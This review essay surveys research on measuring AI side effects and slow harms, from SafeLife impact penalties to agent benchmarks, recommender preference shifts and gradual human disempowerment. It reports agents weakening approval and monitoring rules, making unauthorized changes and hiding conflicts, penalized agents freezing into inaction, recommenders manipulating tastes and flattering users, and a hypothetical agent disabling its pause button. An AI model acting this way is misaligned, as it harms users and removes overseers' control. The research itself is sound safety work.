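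SafeLife adds an agent that can walk and create or remove cells next to it. The agent earns rewards for building patterns in marked squares, removing red cells, and reaching an exit. Green cells don't affect the reward, but they form fragile patterns close to where the agent works. Removing one green cell can make the rest of its pattern collapse or spread. The agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it, because the cells around the agent neither die nor come to life. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

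### How SafeLife scores side effects

The score compares the level after the agent has acted with the same level without the agent:

1. When the agent's episode ends after $t$ steps, the simulator continues without the agent and samples 1,000 successive states.
2. A copy of the starting level runs for $t$ steps with no agent, and the simulator samples another 1,000 states from there.
3. For each square, the simulator calculates the share of each set of states in which a green cell occupies that square. This gives two density maps.
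4. The score is the *earth-mover distance* between the maps, the smallest total cost of rearranging one into the other.

Moving one cell's worth of density a distance of $d$ squares, counted horizontally and vertically, adds $\tanh(d/5)$ to the score. A cell that ends up one square away therefore adds about 0.2, one that ends up five squares away adds about 0.76, and one that disappears adds 1.

This is the initial inaction baseline, applied once at the end of the episode. The inaction rollout weights all 1,000 steps equally, so if a pattern collapses 500 steps after the agent leaves, the collapse still counts for half of the pattern's full value. In a discounted rollout with $\gamma=0.99$, it would count for less than 1%.

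Averaging removes most of the effect of chaos, as with the chaotic weather in the reservoir example, so a chaotic pattern that the agent disturbs adds little to the score if it soon grows back. Wainwright and Eckersley average over time within a single run, assuming that this gives roughly the same result as averaging over many runs. With 1,000 samples, noise still makes two runs without any agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells.

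The score counts each separate loss in full, so destroying ten four-cell patterns adds 40, and the tenth adds as much as the first. But the score is the same whether the agent caused ten small disturbances or one that spread to ten patterns, and it leaves out damage that the agent repaired before the end of the episode.

Wainwright and Eckersley intended this score only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells, but its results would not show whether it could avoid side effects that nobody had listed.

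Training used a simple penalty with a starting-state baseline. The agent loses $\lambda$ points when a cell changes from its starting value and gets them back if the cell returns to that value. The table shows average results over 100 test levels for the task of removing red cells. Each side-effect score is a fraction of the largest possible score for that level.

| Levels | Weight $\lambda$ | Share of task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
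|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Static | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Static | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| With spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the static levels, the penalty reduced damage but also somewhat reduced task performance. In levels with spawners, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised yellow side effects from 0.09, about what random noise alone would produce, to 0.91. This is interference by an agent that learned from experience in a large environment. The penalty gave it an incentive to destroy the new yellow cells, and even the spawners, to keep the level close to its starting state.

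### Testing a stepwise penalty

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, using the stepwise penalty without dividing by Scale. They trained the agent with the stepwise baseline, then scored its side effects against the initial inaction baseline. The agent never saw this score during training.

SafeLife has billions of possible states, too many to draw a random reward for each one, as the earlier experiments had done. Turner and colleagues instead generated an auxiliary reward in three stages:

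1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. A neural network called an *autoencoder* learned to compress each observation into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
3. A second network trained for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could attain after each action.

The agent then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The main comparison was with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), but no penalty. Another agent, Naive, received a penalty for every difference from the starting state.

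| Task | AUP side effects compared with PPO | AUP reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced total damage in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. In the static tasks, Naive roughly matched or beat AUP on side effects but earned less reward. A static world stays at its starting state if the agent does nothing, so Naive's penalty closely matched the final score. Near the spawners, Naive usually earned no reward.

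The AUP agent had other failures. In the task with more green cells, it took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made it more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. It also did poorly with more than two auxiliary functions, although AUP had needed about five in the earlier grid worlds. Turner and colleagues had no confirmed explanation for this.

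Results also depended on the levels. Each agent trained on eight randomly generated levels and was scored on those same levels. In a separate set of runs on the easiest building task, with the same standard settings but different levels, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's instead of 28%. When every episode took place in a new level, one version of AUP still reduced side effects substantially without losing reward, so the benefit wasn't limited to levels the agent had seen before.

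### What the scores show about slow change

These results are evidence that a stepwise penalty can reduce damage over hundreds of steps, even when the final score measures something different. But they don't show that it detects slow effects. With the agents' discount factor of 0.97, a loss 300 steps ahead keeps only about 0.01% of its weight, so it barely affects the penalty. The penalty probably worked because broken patterns in SafeLife usually settle or start to regrow quickly.

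Turner and colleagues also proved a bound that helps explain which changes the penalty targets. If an auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent can get from one state to another and back with at most $k$ steps each way, its attainable utility in the two states differs by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.97$, the limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to reverse, about 8.7 for one that takes ten steps, and 33 for an irreversible one. An agent can therefore move a crate back and forth with little penalty per step. The penalty can be too low for a slow effect if each step is easy to reverse but the accumulated change is not.

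Turner and colleagues left SafeLife's navigation levels for future work, though these would have been a better test of foresight. On the way to the exit, the agent can walk through fragile green patterns that oscillate or chaotic yellow ones that grow back. Disturbing either looks similar at first, but only the green damage lasts. Wainwright and Eckersley's unpenalized agent reached the exit 64% of the time, with a green side-effect score of 0.62. Adding a starting-state penalty with a weight of 0.1 cut the exit rate to 7% without reducing the damage.

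Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, also trained agents on a step-by-step measure and scored them at the end of the episode, but tested them on 100 levels the agents had never seen. They trained one agent only to keep its impact low. A second agent learned the task, with a penalty when its action probabilities were very different from the first agent's.

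In most tasks, using a cautious agent to guide another agent worked about as well as subtracting an impact penalty from the reward. In levels that changed on their own, an agent trained with the penalty failed to learn to remove red cells, and it caused little damage because it did so little. Agents guided by a cautious agent learned the task. A cautious agent trained on one task could also guide an agent on another without further training. However, Miret and colleagues picked the settings they judged to best balance reward and side effects.

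Turner included the AUP experiments in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). More recent tests of side effects use language-model agents that change files, calendars and databases. These tests mostly measure what existing models do, without training them on an impact penalty.

### Boiling the Frog

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether such agents make unsafe changes when a user's requests escalate gradually. The benchmark has 157 chains of requests, each up to 20 turns long. The agent can list, read and write files in a simulated office folder, and its changes persist from one turn to the next.

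Most chains begin with harmless edits, then add pressure, and then include a request that would make a file unsafe, for example by weakening a safety control. The system saves the files before and after each turn. Fixed rules and a separate language model then check whether the file has reached an unsafe state defined in advance. An agent that agrees to the request but leaves the file safe doesn't fail.

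Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of 1,403 cases. The judge was uncertain in another 20%, which the benchmark doesn't count as failures. If all of those cases were failures, the rate would be 64%.

| Model | Unsafe changes | Harmless turns in which it changed a file |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| Devstral 2512 | 50.6% | 61.4% |
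| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 81.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.8% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 91.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 65.0% |

The last column helps distinguish careful agents from inactive ones. When GPT-5.3 Codex ran in a different software environment, unsafe changes fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but it changed files in only 6.4% of harmless turns. It became safer mainly by doing almost nothing, as the SafeLife agents did with a high penalty weight.

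The unsafe rate was highest (93.3%) in chains that tested for loss of human control. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that agents may not recognize a small edit to an approval or monitoring rule as dangerous, because it resembles routine office work.

The evidence that gradual escalation itself causes failures is weaker. Failure rates were higher when the unsafe request came between the third and tenth turns than when it came first. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 72% of the slowly escalating chains, but rarely when the request came early. But the groups contain different chains, so the requests themselves may account for some of the difference. A stronger test would put the same request into the same folder at different turns.

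Bisconti and colleagues ran each chain only once per model, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The panel included small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. The agents had no email or web browser, and no other people worked in the folder.

*Boiling the Frog* tests how an agent responds to requests and includes no impact penalty. The conversation escalates gradually, but the unsafe change can be a single edit, and comparing the file before and after that turn would reveal it. The user also asks for the edit, so it isn't a side effect in the way a broken vase is.

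Researchers could use the same setup to test for cumulative change. Nothing in the folder changes by itself, so an untouched copy can serve as the fixed baseline. The system already keeps such a copy and records every turn. At the end, researchers could compare every file with the copy, including files that no request mentioned.

### Final states, traces and other people's work

Many benchmarks compare the final state of an agent's environment with an expected state, mainly to decide whether the agent completed its task. *Aegis* (2025) uses five benchmarks that define both an expected final state and a correct sequence of tool calls. An ordinary check for task success can miss side effects because it specifies what must be true at the end, but not everything that should have stayed the same.

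*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a separate check for such changes. Its benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorized. After a run, a program repeats the agent's successful changes on a copy of the starting state to check whether they achieve the goal. It also compares every change in the *trace*, the record of the agent's steps, with the authorized list. This can reveal an unauthorized change even if the agent later reversed it, which a comparison of final states would miss.

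Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. Among successful runs with clear instructions, the rate was 4.1%.

These rates count runs, so a run with one unauthorized change counts the same as a run with ten. The check also treats each change separately. If a user authorizes an agent to delete one old record per request, a thousand requests can empty an archive without a violation. The benchmark's runs are too short to test this, since each stops after at most 16 steps.

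*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent needs something that another task is already using, such as disk space or a meeting room. Before the agent starts, the system confirms that the existing task is running properly and blocks the agent's task. At the end, one check tests whether the agent completed its task, and another tests whether the existing task still works.

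Across 17 models and 268 cases, the agent completed its own task and made the other task fail in 44.5% of runs. In 31.9% of those runs, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor how the agent had resolved it. Telling the agent not to affect existing tasks reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

This is close to the initial inaction baseline, because the existing task would normally have continued if the agent had done nothing. But the check at the end is pass or fail, so an agent that slowed the task by 1% a hundred times would have no measured impact until the task failed the check.

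*LatentRiskBench* (2026) is more directly relevant to gradual change. It contains sequences in which the last action looks harmless by itself and is risky only because of the state the environment has reached. A monitor that is given only the last action lacks the information to detect the risk, so the benchmark can measure how much reconstructing the state helps. The cases were written to have this property, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The benchmark also relies on a language model to reconstruct the state and judge the risk. Human annotators checked some of its judgements, but a bias shared by language models could still affect the results.

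None of these language-model benchmarks trains an agent on its accumulated impact or stops it at an impact limit. The safety budget that Pan and colleagues tested comes closer, but it restarts with each workflow. To test slow accumulation, researchers could give an agent hundreds of separate requests in the same workspace, without resetting it, and compare the final workspace with an untouched copy. They could then repeat the requests separately with a stepwise penalty, a limit on each action and a running total of impact, to see which reduces the final difference while the agent still does its work.

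## Measuring slow change in people's preferences and power

Researchers can't keep an untouched copy of a person or a country to compare with the one an agent has affected, as they can with a file folder. People and institutions also change without AI, often for the better, so even a perfect forecast of what would happen without the agent wouldn't be enough to determine which changes count as damage.

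### Recommender systems that change what people like

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show a user. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that maximizes long-term clicks can get more of them by changing what the user likes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting these shifts before a system goes live and penalizing them.

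In their model, a user's preferences at time $t$ are a list of numbers $u_t$, and each item is a list $x$ of the same length. The item's value to the user is $x^\top u_t$, which is high when the item matches the user's tastes. Nobody can observe $u_t$ directly, so the method infers it:

1. A neural network reads the lists of items a user has seen and the choices the user made, and estimates the user's next preferences.
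2. An assumed rule, under which people usually pick items they value more, turns those preferences into predicted choices. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices.
3. To test a new recommender, the designer simulates the user. The recommender offers a list, the model picks an item, and both join the history that the network reads at the next step.

The designer then compares the forecast with "safe shifts", meaning changes in preference that the designer is willing to trust:

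$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi}-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$ under recommender $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what the user likes at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what the user would have liked after a safe shift. $D$ is large when people enjoy what they pick only because the recommender changed their preferences. Because $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, a slow shift adds more to $D$ at each step as it grows. But $D$ covers only the items people pick, so it doesn't change if a user who watches only football gradually loses interest in opera.

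Carroll and colleagues tried two reference points for measuring preference change. The first is the user's initial preferences. Like a starting state baseline, it encourages interference, in this case by keeping the user's tastes from changing. The second is the "natural" shift, which would ideally be how tastes develop in someone who could see and weigh everything available. No such person exists, so they used a recommender that picks items at random instead. This is an initial inaction baseline with random lists as the noop, although random lists also influence people.

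The experiments used simulated users because true preferences can be observed only in a simulation. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those directions. The penalized recommenders maximized the value of the chosen items under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally. Apart from scale, this is the same as maximizing engagement minus a third of $D$ for each reference.

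| Recommender | Value under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users in one region of the circle. The items those users chose had no value under their initial preferences. The penalty reduced the recommender's engagement by about 30%, but users then chose items that also suited their initial and natural preferences.

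These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues scored the recommenders with the learned model instead, the penalized long-term recommender still scored higher than the unpenalized one, but the model underestimated the damage. It estimated the unpenalized recommender's value under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The recorded histories were also only ten steps long, so they provide little evidence about forecasts over months. The simulation was set up to reward manipulation, which may not be true of every real platform.

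### Which preferences should set the standard

Better forecasts wouldn't settle which preferences to use as the reference. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight standards for judging an AI whose actions can change a person's state of mind, $\theta$, and with it the person's reward function, $R_\theta$.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He starts out opposed and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates every later exposure at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him yields a total of $100(H-2)$ over $H$ steps, which is positive when $H$ is at least 3.

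| Standard | Preferences that judge each step | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Converting Bob, given at least three steps |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Converting Bob, even in one step |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Locking people into early views |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Some harmful influence, but no help in outgrowing those preferences |
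| Constrained real-time | Those at that step, which must develop as they would without the AI | Often only inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, ignoring all later steps | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One set the designer considers correct | Whatever that set favours |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on engagement come closest to the real-time standard. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closest to the final standard, which would help explain why they flatter users.

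Under the initial standard, the AI gains nothing by making people easier to please, so this standard looks safest. But if Bob already believes the theories when the AI arrives, the AI will keep him a believer and win him back if he starts to doubt. Updating the baseline each year by asking him again doesn't help, because by then he will ask for more of what the AI has been giving him.

This standard can also push people away from where they started. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An AI that acts on his initial ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him in that life, which he later rates at −10 per step. The natural-shifts standard fails here too, because without the AI he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

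A shorter planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to produce a benefit, but it also hides harms that develop slowly. For example, clickbait raises engagement today and erodes trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, accepts a policy $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

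where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from state of mind $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy beats by every judgement. For Bob, only doing nothing passes, because the unconverted Bob objects to everything else.

The numbers alone can't establish whether an influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same structure can make the influence look welcome. Suppose Bob dreads exercise, and one unpleasant session makes him love it. Every number could stay the same, yet most people would want the AI to go ahead. A measure of preference change can therefore flag a shift for people to review, but it can't determine whether the shift was legitimate.

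### Influence that declines without a decisive event

An AI could reduce people's power to act on their preferences without changing those preferences. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and they spend it on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of this work, people lose that leverage, even if elections and markets continue as before. The paper compares the result to states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to respond to their citizens.

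None of this requires a hostile AI or a sudden jump in capability. Each company or ministry replaces people for ordinary reasons, and those that hold back fall behind. Solving one problem can also worsen another. If a government taxes AI profits to support people without work, they have an income but now depend on the state, which depends less on them. GDP and public services might improve throughout, so the usual indicators would give no warning.

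An impact penalty on a single agent would probably miss this. The agent's task is to do the work people used to do, so replacing them isn't clearly a side effect. And if a competitor's agent would otherwise have taken the job, the inaction baseline already includes the loss (the attribution problem). Kulveit and colleagues would instead monitor whole societies, for example through AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They concede that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a society serves its people. A rising AI share of GDP could mean that people are losing influence, or that they have better tools.

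Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to stop this change even if they notice it. Companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and AI-run policing could make protest less effective.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this scenario is unconvincing because it extends a technical trend and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people interpret new technology, organize against it and fight over it, and just expecting very advanced AI could set off major conflict before it arrives. The path might then branch, reverse or jump.

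Jedlička overstates the omission, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and give reasons it might fail. But they don't estimate how strong it would be compared with the incentives to automate, and their reasons show only that it could fail. Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed either, and he calls his historical comparisons mainly heuristic. They disagree about how likely the decline is. Even if he is right that people will push back, people will have to notice the decline before they do, which is a reason to measure it.

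### Counting who can still decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, offers a way to measure this erosion. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A coalition is *decisive* for a choice if its members can settle the matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would end this power. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

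In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Suppose AIs replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The coalitions change in composition but not in number or size. With two AI members, people still hold a majority but can decide by themselves only if all three agree. Replacing one more person lets the AIs decide by themselves. Comparing each committee with the previous one would show only a single changed seat every time, which is why Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking composition over the long run. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that each decision to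 delegate might make perfect sense, but thousands or millions of them add up to a situation in which no human really decides anything.

In the model, this outcome can come about in three ways: people drop out of decisions, AIs gain a say in them, or AIs control the agenda. A head count doesn't detect agenda control. For example, if an AI picks three job candidates out of 500 and five people vote on the three, every coalition still consists only of people. Boudreaux therefore also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one AI handles.

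The model also yields an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. RAND calls this state irreversible for practical reasons. The AIs in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. The definition doesn't quite match a loss of human control, because a human dictator meets it, while a committee of five AIs with ten minimal coalitions does not. Whether the coalitions are made up of humans or AIs therefore matters even at the end state.

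Moon and Boudreaux propose setting minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions and testing whether organizations can still go back to human decision-making, much as the town in the earlier example could have its crew run the pumps regularly. As of June 2026, RAND was still developing the "agency audits" that would apply the model to new AI systems.

### A metric of human power

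Attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure what people could achieve. The power of person $h$ in state $s$ is

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The sum runs over all the goals $g$ the person might have, including ones they don't have now. $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried, given what they know, the mistakes they make and how others behave. Someone who can choose among $k$ goals and be sure of reaching any of them has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so eight such goals give 3 bits.

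Setting $\zeta$ above 1 favours reliability. With $\zeta=2$, two options that always work give 1 bit, while four options that each work half the time give $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits.

To combine people, let $X_h$ be the sum inside the logarithm. The AI's reward in each state is

$$U(s)=-\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}$$

With $\xi=1$ and $\eta$ close to 1, a person with $k$ sure options contributes about $-1/k$. Dropping from 100 options to 99 lowers the reward by 0.0001, and dropping from two to one lowers it by 0.5. Each further loss counts more, whereas under relative reachability the tenth broken vase hardly counted, so this measure suits slow erosion much better. No gain to someone who already has at least two options can make up for reducing another person from two options to one. But the AI still discounts future rewards, by a factor of 0.99 a step in Heitzig and Potham's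 experiment, so distant losses of power count for little.

In that proof-of-concept experiment, a single locked door separated one simulated person from part of a small grid world. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

Because the metric covers all possible goals, using it doesn't require deciding which preferences should count. For the same reason, it is almost insensitive to changes in preference. An AI that converted Bob would not change his measured power, as long as he could still reach the same range of goals.

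### Maximizing power instead of penalizing change

Suppose a person has 64 sure options, or 6 bits. Without the agent, they would end up with 32 because local services keep closing. The table compares four things the agent could do, with each deviation measured once, at the end.

| What the agent does | Power in bits | Change from the start | Change from initial inaction | Loss from initial inaction |
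|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the decline alone | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops the decline | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raises options to 256 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Speeds the decline up, to 16 options | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes power prefers 256 options. Penalizing change from the starting state favours stopping a slow decline, while penalizing change from what would have happened if the agent had never acted favours leaving the decline alone. This second penalty also treats stopping the decline as no better than speeding it up, unless it counts only losses. Maximizing power needs no baseline, so it counts a slow decline regardless of who causes it and doesn't require a forecast of the world without the agent.

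However, a penalty is lowest when the agent does little, while a maximizer always has a reason to do more, including things the metric scores wrongly. Heitzig and Potham partly address this with "soft" maximization, in which the agent favours better actions but doesn't always pick the best one. They still expect some troubling behaviour. The agent might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped people reach their goals. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries only it can use. If it judged itself very helpful, it might disable its own pause button so that it could keep helping.

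The metric overlooks people's dependence on the AI, which is its biggest gap for detecting gradual disempowerment. It measures what people can achieve with the AI's help, so a town that can no longer run its own pumps still scores well as long as the AI runs them. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against human power, so that the metric would also reflect how well people could cope without the AI.

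A designer could also use $W_h$ in an ordinary impact penalty that counts only losses, instead of having the agent maximize it. The agent would then have no reason to expand people's options without limit, or to disable its pause button for their sake. But the designer would again need a baseline, which means estimating how much power people would have had without the agent.
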